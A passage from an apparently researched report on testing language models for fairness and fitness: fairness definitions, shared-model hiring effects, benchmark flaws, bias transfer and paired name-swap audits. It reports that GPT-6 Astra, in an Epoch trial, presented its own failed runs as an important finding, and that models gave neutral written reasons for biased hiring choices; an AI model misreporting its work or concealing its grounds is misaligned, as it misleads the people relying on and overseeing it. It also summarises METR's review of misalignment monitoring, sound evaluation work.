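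The characteristics a tool should ignore also vary by use. A lender should disregard gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. A model trained to ignore every characteristic that is sensitive in some use would have too little information to be useful. The definitions of fairness for individuals also depend on the use, because each task would need its own measure of similarity or its own causal account.

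The last premise, which Dwork and Ilvento proved, is that a system made of fair components can still be unfair. For example, suppose a web page has room for one advertisement, and two people who are equally qualified for a job, Ana and Ben, visit it. A job advertiser bids to reach each of them with probability 0.5, which is fair. A grocery service bids for Ana with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana buys more groceries, and it outbids the job advertiser whenever both want the space. Ana sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10, and Ben with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40. Each advertiser is fair at its own task, but Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the job advertisement.

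Dwork and Ilvento also show that the order of decisions can matter. If a company interviews people as they apply and stops at the first good candidate, friends of the staff who hear about the job early have an advantage, even if every interview is fair. Components that look unfair can also form a fair system if they are combined carefully, so testing one component shows little about whether the whole system is fair. A simple remedy in the advertising case is to choose at random which advertiser considers each person and then let that advertiser decide fairly, but someone has to design the whole system to include this step. A developer that tests only its model has no control over the search tool, ranking rule or human reviewer that a deployer adds.

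### What the argument leaves possible

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions might avoid the problems, and that nobody has yet measured how far a model can partly satisfy the existing definitions. An earlier version, *Dubious Debiasing*, describes the target more exactly as a general "guarantee, stamp, or certificate" of fairness. That is a high bar, since no recruiter could guarantee fair decisions about every kind of person in every kind of job either.

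Even without a certificate of fairness for every use, testers can still compare two models on narrower properties, such as how much their résumé scores change when only the name changes, or how many errors they make in a particular dialect. A developer can measure these properties before it knows every customer. If one model does much worse, a deployer has a good reason to choose another or to test the weaker one more thoroughly.

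The argument also loses much of its force once a deployer fixes the use. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, offer a way to write down what fairness means for that use. The tester names the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that should not affect who gets it, and the factors that may. The requirement is then

F(benefit | s, d) = F(benefit | s′, d)

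where F is the distribution of the benefit, s and s′ are any two values of the factors that should not matter, and d is the level of the factors that may. For the recruitment firm, the benefit is an interview, s might be age or race, and d is skill. For the school's tutor, the benefit is a useful explanation, s might be a pupil's dialect, and d might be how much the pupil already knows.

Some of the earlier definitions are special cases of this formula. If d is whether an applicant is qualified, the formula gives equal error rates, and if nothing counts as a legitimate reason for a difference, it gives equal selection rates. Choosing a definition is therefore partly a moral decision about what may justify unequal results, and Truong and colleagues do not claim to settle it. A firm and its applicants could still disagree about whether a five-year career break belongs in s or d, but they could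 see what they disagreed about. Raman and colleagues address the missing context differently, through duties to disclose and evaluate.

### When fairness means treating groups differently

Many published tests of language models assume that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group a question mentions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 made this assumption. A model could get full marks on such a test by ignoring group differences.

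Ignoring differences between groups of people is sometimes a mistake. The US military draft applies only to men. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues report that Claude once described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

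Eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions test whether a model distinguishes between groups only when it should. In half of each set, the right answer treats groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the number of questions in the second half where the model wrongly distinguished between groups. A model that never distinguishes scores zero on both, and one that always does loses marks on contextual awareness.

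Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising real differences. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always reduced difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was when told to be fair. Instructions that encouraged distinctions led models to also draw them where they should not.

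Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are dated. Half of the eight question sets concern facts, but the other half depend on values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit from underrepresented groups. Someone who rejects that policy would not accept the answer key, which is one reason Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight sets. Still, the factual questions alone show that identical treatment cannot be the test of fairness for every use. A deployer may be reassured by a high score on a benchmark that rewards identical answers when choosing a shortlisting tool, but worried by the same score when choosing a tool that advises on pregnancy or religious accommodation.

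### When many deployers share one model

Even if every deployer chose a suitable definition of fairness and met it, the combined result could still be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento note that a student may care about getting into at least one college, and that fair decisions by each college do not ensure that this outcome is fair. The same applies to job applicants.

Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If their screens are independent, the chance that all five reject a person who applies to each of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same screen on the same information, the chance is 50%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could tell from its own figures whether the screens were independent or shared.

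*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization and proposes that it increases when decision-makers share components, such as training data or a model. In the experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so audits that compare only group averages may miss some of it. Results for general-purpose models were mixed and depended heavily on how each deployer had adapted the model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that sharing is common partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

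Buying models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

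Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the employers had used one model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%, so variety helped a great deal. If 20 employers had instead chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview. The main difficulty in interpreting such figures is that some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

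Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, partly separated shared good judgement from shared bias. They tested ten openly available models, each in its raw form and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Each model chose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's apparent race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin flip, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The raw models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models 17.3%.

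Most of the increase came from agreement about skills and experience, because post-trained models gave more weight to how well an applicant matched the job. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Among the post-trained models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, averaging 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. These rates show how a modest bias can add up when many models share it, but they are not estimates for the real job market, because the models were fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full résumés.

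Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the usual conclusion from such arithmetic. If five employers have one vacancy each, five people get jobs whether or not the employers share a screen. With a shared screen, once the first employer hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next employer's first choice. The contrast between 3% and 50% assumes that every employer accepts everyone above a fixed bar, which in effect creates more jobs when the screens differ. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that sharing an algorithm does not necessarily make a whole group more likely to miss out, and that bias may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in many.

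The simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support them. When 30 employers could each hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. When employers chose at random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

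Employers did worst with a single shared model picked at random and best when each used a recent model from a different company, although those models tended to agree. Accuracy can therefore be worth some loss of variety, but not always. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows in a theoretical model that two competing firms can end up worse off by both adopting the same algorithm, even though it is more accurate than either firm's own method. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied judgements carry more information. They reply that one system could combine several algorithms, but are unsure whether that is practical.

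Their objection holds for the number of people hired when jobs are scarce. It does not show that the right people are hired. If most models give older applicants lower scores because of their age, a fixed number of jobs will still go disproportionately to the young. The objection is also weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A bank may lend to everyone above a set score, so an error shared across models can deny someone credit they would have received under a different model. In medicine, a patient who seeks a second opinion gains little if both clinics rely on a model that misses the same symptom.

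A test of one tool at one organisation cannot show any of this. New York City requires employers to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms share an algorithm or use models that make similar mistakes. The data for a first check often exist already. Developers run their models on the same benchmark questions, so anyone with the models' answers can count how often two models make the same mistake. For hiring, Bone and colleagues want regulators to run a standard audit across firms, because no single firm can see how closely its rejections match those of other firms.

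## Developers' tests before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before customers have found most of its uses. Applications such as the recruitment firm's shortlisting tool or the clinic's inbox may not exist yet, so the developer tests the model on large sets of fixed tasks instead. It publishes the scores, which are often the first evidence a deployer sees.

### What developers test for

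Capability benchmarks count how many tasks a model completes, and bias benchmarks compare its answers about different groups of people. Safety benchmarks are designed to provoke harmful behaviour. Refusal tests check whether a model declines dangerous requests but still answers harmless ones, such as a parent's question about which cleaning products are poisonous.

OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports a typical capability result. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These figures are good evidence that Astra is better and faster at those tasks, but they do not measure how often it would correctly update a patient's record in a clinic's own software.

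The same post includes a safety test. OpenAI chose computer tasks that were likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often Astra fails in ordinary use. It found that Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes than the other leading models it tried. To compare the models fairly, OpenAI ran them all with the same generic software and left out the automatic review and confirmation steps that its own products normally add. Astra did better still in those products, but a company that builds its own application on Astra may be closer to the test conditions unless it adds similar protections.

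Software around a model can also change what a test measures. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened every prompt to that model for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Anthropic's system refused each flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 never received it. The coding tool that some outside testers used recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who read just the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

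### One bias item, step by step

WinoBias is a set of 3,160 sentences that tests whether a model links occupations to a gender. In an item built the same way, the tester gives the model the sentence "The nurse thanked the mechanic and gave him a card" and asks whether "him" refers to the nurse or the mechanic. The grammar allows only the mechanic, even when the tester changes "him" to "her". A model that switches its answer to the nurse after this change is following a gender stereotype instead of the grammar.

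Other sentences are ambiguous, such as "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was running late." Either person could be late, so no answer is wrong. But if a model chooses the mechanic more often when the sentence has "he" than when it has "she", the pronoun is affecting its choice.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, score each occupation by subtraction:

selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation with a male pronoun − rate with a female pronoun

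If a model chooses "mechanic" in 70% of the relevant sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, its bias for mechanics is +40 percentage points. If the rates for "nurse" are 25% and 65%, its bias for nurses is −40 points. These would average to zero, so the researchers drop the minus signs before averaging, which gives 40.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 99% of the unambiguous sentences right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 97% when it did not. Its average selection bias was under 3 points on those sentences but 17 points on the ambiguous ones. A developer that reported only the accuracy figures would have made the model look almost free of bias. Even the fuller result covers only pronouns. It gives a recruitment firm a reason to check how a shortlisting tool treats women who apply to be mechanics, but it does not show that the tool rejects them.

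### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

A deployer also needs to know whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this question, known as construct validity, particularly for abstract qualities such as safety and robustness. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring problems in what the benchmarks were meant to measure, the tasks they used and how answers were scored. These problems weaken the conclusions drawn from the scores, so the paper gives benchmark designers eight recommendations with detailed guidance.

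*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists several faults in tests besides leaked questions. Some answer keys contain mistakes, and selective reporting by companies has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. Changing only the names of the people in arithmetic problems can shift a model's score considerably.

Benchmarks still have such faults. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to give a general failure rate, but a deployer cannot assume that a published benchmark is sound.

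Rapid progress also makes models harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A test that separated good models from poor ones a year ago may now be easy for all of them.

### Predicting performance on a new task

No developer can test every use of a model, so researchers have looked for ways to predict performance from existing test results. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, whose summary The Living Library reprints, rate each test question on 18 scales, one for each kind of mental demand. A question about a drug dose, for instance, might demand a lot of specialist knowledge and a little arithmetic. The researchers use a model's results on many rated questions to build a profile of its abilities, then compare that profile with the demands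 of a new question to predict how the model will do on it.

In a trial with 15 models and 63 tasks, the scales forecast success on individual questions better than strong rival methods that don't explain their forecasts, especially when the tasks and benchmarks were new. The scales also show what a benchmark requires. If a supposed reasoning test mostly requires knowledge of obscure facts, a low score on it is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Such mismatches help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason.

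This method could suit deployers well, because a clinic, for example, could rate its own patients' questions on the same scales. But the forecast would still cover only single questions, not problems caused by a confusing interface or by a nurse who approves drafts without reading them.

Kearns's "structured capabilities" model starts from the scores alone and works back to a few underlying abilities. In simplified form, it is

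B = L[w log n] + E

B contains the models' scores on each task, and n is the number of parameters in each model. The weights w describe how strongly size affects each ability, L describes how much each task depends on each ability, and E is everything else, including measurement error. Kearns also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows.

The size term is meant to fix a problem with factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find abilities behind test scores. When Kearns applied ordinary factor analysis to 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation, and it seemed to reflect mostly model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no size term gave almost the same split, so the curve was probably the main reason the dominant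 factor broke up.

Kearns then tested the forecasts. He left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the missing task related to those abilities. He could then predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Earlier method based on combined benchmark scores | 1.473 |
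| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more often than not. The tasks were short puzzles, such as working out who is lying or reading facts from a table of penguins. Success at predicting a model's performance on one puzzle from its performance on others is weak evidence that the method can predict how a model will handle a worried caller.

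### Whether general scores predict real work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the overall score can hide differences that matter to a deployer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. A software firm that chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purpose.

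Epoch has also compared the index with its own daily work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of this work. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

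Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on Epoch's everyday work, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

Epoch is a single research organisation with a small set of tasks, and other tests cover other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Both tests used realistic work, but a clinic could not choose a model from either test alone.

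The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a freelance project as a success only if human judges find the model's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5, an earlier version, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark began. Under this rule, a model can meet most of the requirements on every project and still score close to zero, because one serious fault may lead a client to reject the work.

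General scores are somewhat informative. Models that did well on one of Kearns's 19 tasks tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. A deployer can reasonably use an index to rule out weak models, but should compare the rest on its own tasks, even if one leads the index by a few points.

### Whether a model's bias carries over

Deployers add instructions, examples or further training to a model, so a developer's bias score is useful to them only if the bias remains after these changes. The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that it does. Most of the older studies that Sivakumar and colleagues review found little support for this hypothesis, because a model's bias before adaptation was a poor predictor of its bias afterwards. One could conclude from these studies that developers need not test the underlying model for bias.

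Their own results, however, showed a strong correlation between a model's selection bias in how it would continue a sentence and its selection bias when given instructions and a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 for each of the four models tested. On another benchmark, it was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The correlation for gender persisted when the number and content of the worked examples in the prompt changed, and no prompt designed to reduce bias worked consistently.

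The studies differ in three ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **The models.** Most older studies used small models that fill in missing words. Sivakumar and colleagues used much larger ones that predict the next word, as today's chatbots do.
- **The adaptation.** The older studies trained the model further, which changes its parameters and brings in new data. Instructions in a prompt leave the parameters as they were.
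- **The measure.** Many older studies used one measure of bias before adaptation and another afterwards. A low correlation might mean only that the two measured different things.

The type of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One of the older studies, by Cao and colleagues, included next-word prediction models and still found no transfer after further training. The adaptation and the measure are therefore more likely causes, though nobody has yet separated their effects.

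A high correlation also shows only that the pattern of bias stays the same, not the amount. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22 points to 10 when the researchers added instructions, although the same occupations leaned the same way. Both measurements used the same sentences, so the study shows that bias carries over from one way of asking to another. The researchers did not test whether it carries over from pronouns to résumés. In the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, post-training made most models less favourable to older applicants, which suggests that further training can alter a bias as well as pass it on.

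A recruitment firm that only writes instructions for a model should expect the biases the developer found to persist, and should test for those first. If the firm trains the model further, the developer's results are less reliable for the new version, and the firm needs to run new tests.

### Refusals that bias scores miss

A model can also treat people unequally by refusing to answer. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which is reasonable because "I can't assist with that" contains nothing to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what discarding them removes.

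They asked three small models about people who were either American or North Korean and who had various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. Another asked what to do in cases such as a request for housing assistance. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, did so often:

| Prompts | Refusals, North Korean | Refusals, American | Ratio |
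|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What to do | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The researchers then put the refusals back and applied seven scoring tools: two word lists, a classifier trained to spot toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. None identified the gap. Several made the group with more refusals look better treated, because a polite refusal contains no offensive words. With one word list, the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores fell from 2.16 to 1.95 on the first set of prompts. The other list showed a rise, but only because it includes "can" among its hurtful words and the software found that word inside "can't".

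Even a more perceptive judge would miss this unfairness, because it sees one response at a time and the unfairness lies in how often each group is refused. Safety benchmarks do count refusals, but they usually assess whether each one was justified and do not compare rates between groups. A developer could therefore run both kinds of test without detecting the difference in refusal rates.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the answers the model did give. Their original search for refusals missed twenty that used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without a correction, the second ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. All the refusals came from one small model, so the study cannot show how common the problem is in the leading models, but any audit that discards refusals would miss it there too.

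### Outside checks of a developer's safety claims

A developer's safety case may rely on unpublished evidence, which makes outside review valuable. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them.

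METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

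The review shows that a developer can reach a correct conclusion on evidence too weak to establish it. If a model is safe mostly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. Outsiders who could read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The review concerned catastrophic harm, so a clinic cannot learn from it how often a model gives patients bad advice.

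### What developers would report on an evaluation card

Most deployers cannot commission a review like METR's, so they have to rely on what developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for test results that covers each test from design to publication. The proposal is based on 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

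| Stage | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Design | What the test should measure, why, and what makes it valid |
| Before the run | Scoring rules, baselines, and checks for leaked questions or a model that recognises the test |
| The run | Settings, logs and differences between runs |
| Later use | Who can get the data, and who maintains the test |
| Publication | Results and methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work |

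A public website fills in as much of the record as existing sources allow. It shows whether somebody else could rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. More than 96% of the model and test combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. For 180 pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. In those cases, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Where scores from different organisations could be compared, they differed in about half of the comparisons by more than 5%, the researchers' warning level.

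The cards would also break a headline score into its parts. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is actually the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. Deployers need this detail to weight scores by their own mix of tasks.

The cards set no pass mark, and a fully documented test can still be a poor one. They also cannot include settings that a developer has never published. But a clinic could see from a card that a developer had tested its own model, that the settings were missing and that nobody else had reported a result. The clinic could then ask for the settings before relying on the score.

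## Experiments that change only the person described

A paired audit directly measures whether a model would judge the same applicant differently under another name, which benchmark scores seldom show. The tester makes two copies of a case, changes one detail about the person in one of them, and compares the model's answers. If the answers differ consistently over many pairs, that detail must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

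### From job advertisements to language models

Economists first used this method on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names common among white Americans received callbacks about 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with names common among Black Americans. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points, after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

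Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the same design to 14 language models:

1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement they wrote four applicant profiles, with schools, grades and past jobs, and made two copies of each profile. One copy had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.
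3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each copy went in a separate request, so the model never saw the pair together.
4. They counted the pairs in which the two copies got different answers.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names had no effect, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test checks this with the statistic

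(|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) = 186

Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is very unlikely to be an accident.

Comparing a man's name with a woman's can miss an effect that both names share. Webster also tested copies without a name, which revealed two such effects. Compared with having no name, having either a man's or a woman's name lowered the score that Gemini's fast version gave an underqualified applicant and raised the score that Claude's fast version gave a well-qualified one.

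### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a firm wants to detect a two-point gap, such as 51% of one group passing and 49% of the other. If the two groups consist of unrelated applicants, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p₁ = 0.51 and p₂ = 0.49, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.4998/0.0004, or roughly 10,000 applicants per group. Detecting a one-percentage-point gap would take four times as many.

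Matched pairs need fewer cases because they remove the differences between applicants. The approximate number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of pairs with different answers)/(gap)²

GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers differed in 5.8% of pairs, so about 1,100 pairs would be enough to detect a two-point gap. Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed in 15% of pairs, so detecting the same gap would take about 3,000. If a model were so erratic that its answers differed in half the pairs, matching would not reduce the sample size needed. A firm that tested only 200 pairs on a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more, so a finding of "no bias" would be weak evidence against smaller gaps.

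These calculations assume that each pair is a separate piece of evidence. Putting 100 different names on the same ten résumés produces many answers, but they show only how the model treats those ten résumés.

### Why early hiring audits disagreed

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran many such audits and reached opposite conclusions. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) found that Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people across a range of decisions but disfavoured people over 60. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested real applications for teaching jobs and found moderate disparities, which also favoured women and minorities. Four other audits found penalties against the same groups, according to Lukk's review in *FairFund-Bench* (2026).

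Other results were mixed. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) built about 361,000 fictitious résumés from the details of 25,000 real ones and assigned names at random. The models tended to favour women but penalise Black men. In *FAIRE* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, especially in information technology, while Llama 3.3 70B penalised them more than any other group.

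One explanation for the conflicting results is that the models changed. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, while each of the 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral, but they did not test this, and their older generation consists of a single model. Claude 2, also from 2023, already leaned the other way, so age cannot explain every disagreement.

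The bias a model shows can also depend on the task. Lukk points to an audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time. An employer that used the same model for both tasks could favour women in selection but underpay them.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that other details in the prompt can affect bias too. They found little bias with a simple screening prompt that warned against discrimination. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants, even though the warning was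 still there. The models' written reasoning gave neutral grounds for these decisions, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points by finding a model's internal patterns for race and gender and setting them to a neutral midpoint. A deployer that reaches a model only through the developer's servers cannot make that change. But it can include its own job description and company details in an audit, because a test with a bare prompt may not show how its tool behaves.

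### Whether the form of the question changes the answer

Lukk proposed that much of the disagreement came from how auditors asked their questions. He gave 14 models requests for financial aid and had them rate each request from 1 to 5, rank several, or divide $10,000 among them. When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants. When they ranked requests, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white claimants, although they had rated Asian claimants slightly higher. Both effects are small, but an auditor who used only one format would have missed that the direction can change with the format.

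Lukk also compared transparent audits with disguised ones. In a transparent audit, the requests in a prompt are identical apart from the names, so the purpose is obvious. In a disguised audit, the people also have different problems, and the tester rotates names and problems across many prompts so that every group appears equally often with each problem. The typical model split the money equally in every transparent comparison of race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The reason people needed help still had a much larger effect. Claimants whose problem had an external cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

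### The 2026 test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two openly available models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each use, they gave each of 12 profiles 40 different names, which signalled four racial groups and two genders. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time.

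Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women's names against men's, for each use and each type of question. With that many comparisons, about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Ratings for Black names were 0.047 points higher than for white names, which is about half of Lukk's figure and was too uncertain to be significant after the correction.

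An applicant's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but there is not enough data to be certain which effect was larger. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore favour people whose names begin with A, whatever their race.

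The study also shows how easily an audit can produce a false result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. They traced the apparent loss to their schedule, which had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

### What that test could have missed

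A null result is evidence only against effects large enough for the test to detect. The table gives the smallest difference between Black and white names that the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Use | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Ranking, among four applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 points | 0.074 positions |
| Lending | 0.042 points | 0.132 positions |
| Triage | 0.026 points | 0.232 positions |

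The hiring ranking figure includes extra rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran ran after seeing their first results. These let them rule out a penalty against Black names as large as the 0.067 positions that Lukk had found for Asian claimants. They could not do so for lending or triage. The study might well fail to detect a triage model that placed Black patients one position lower in a fifth of its rankings.

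To check their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial penalties to the triage rankings. They measured a penalty of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish penalties of 0.10 or less from zero. They also reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. The effects were in the same directions as his but were too uncertain to confirm either one, so something about the aid requests may explain the original reversal.

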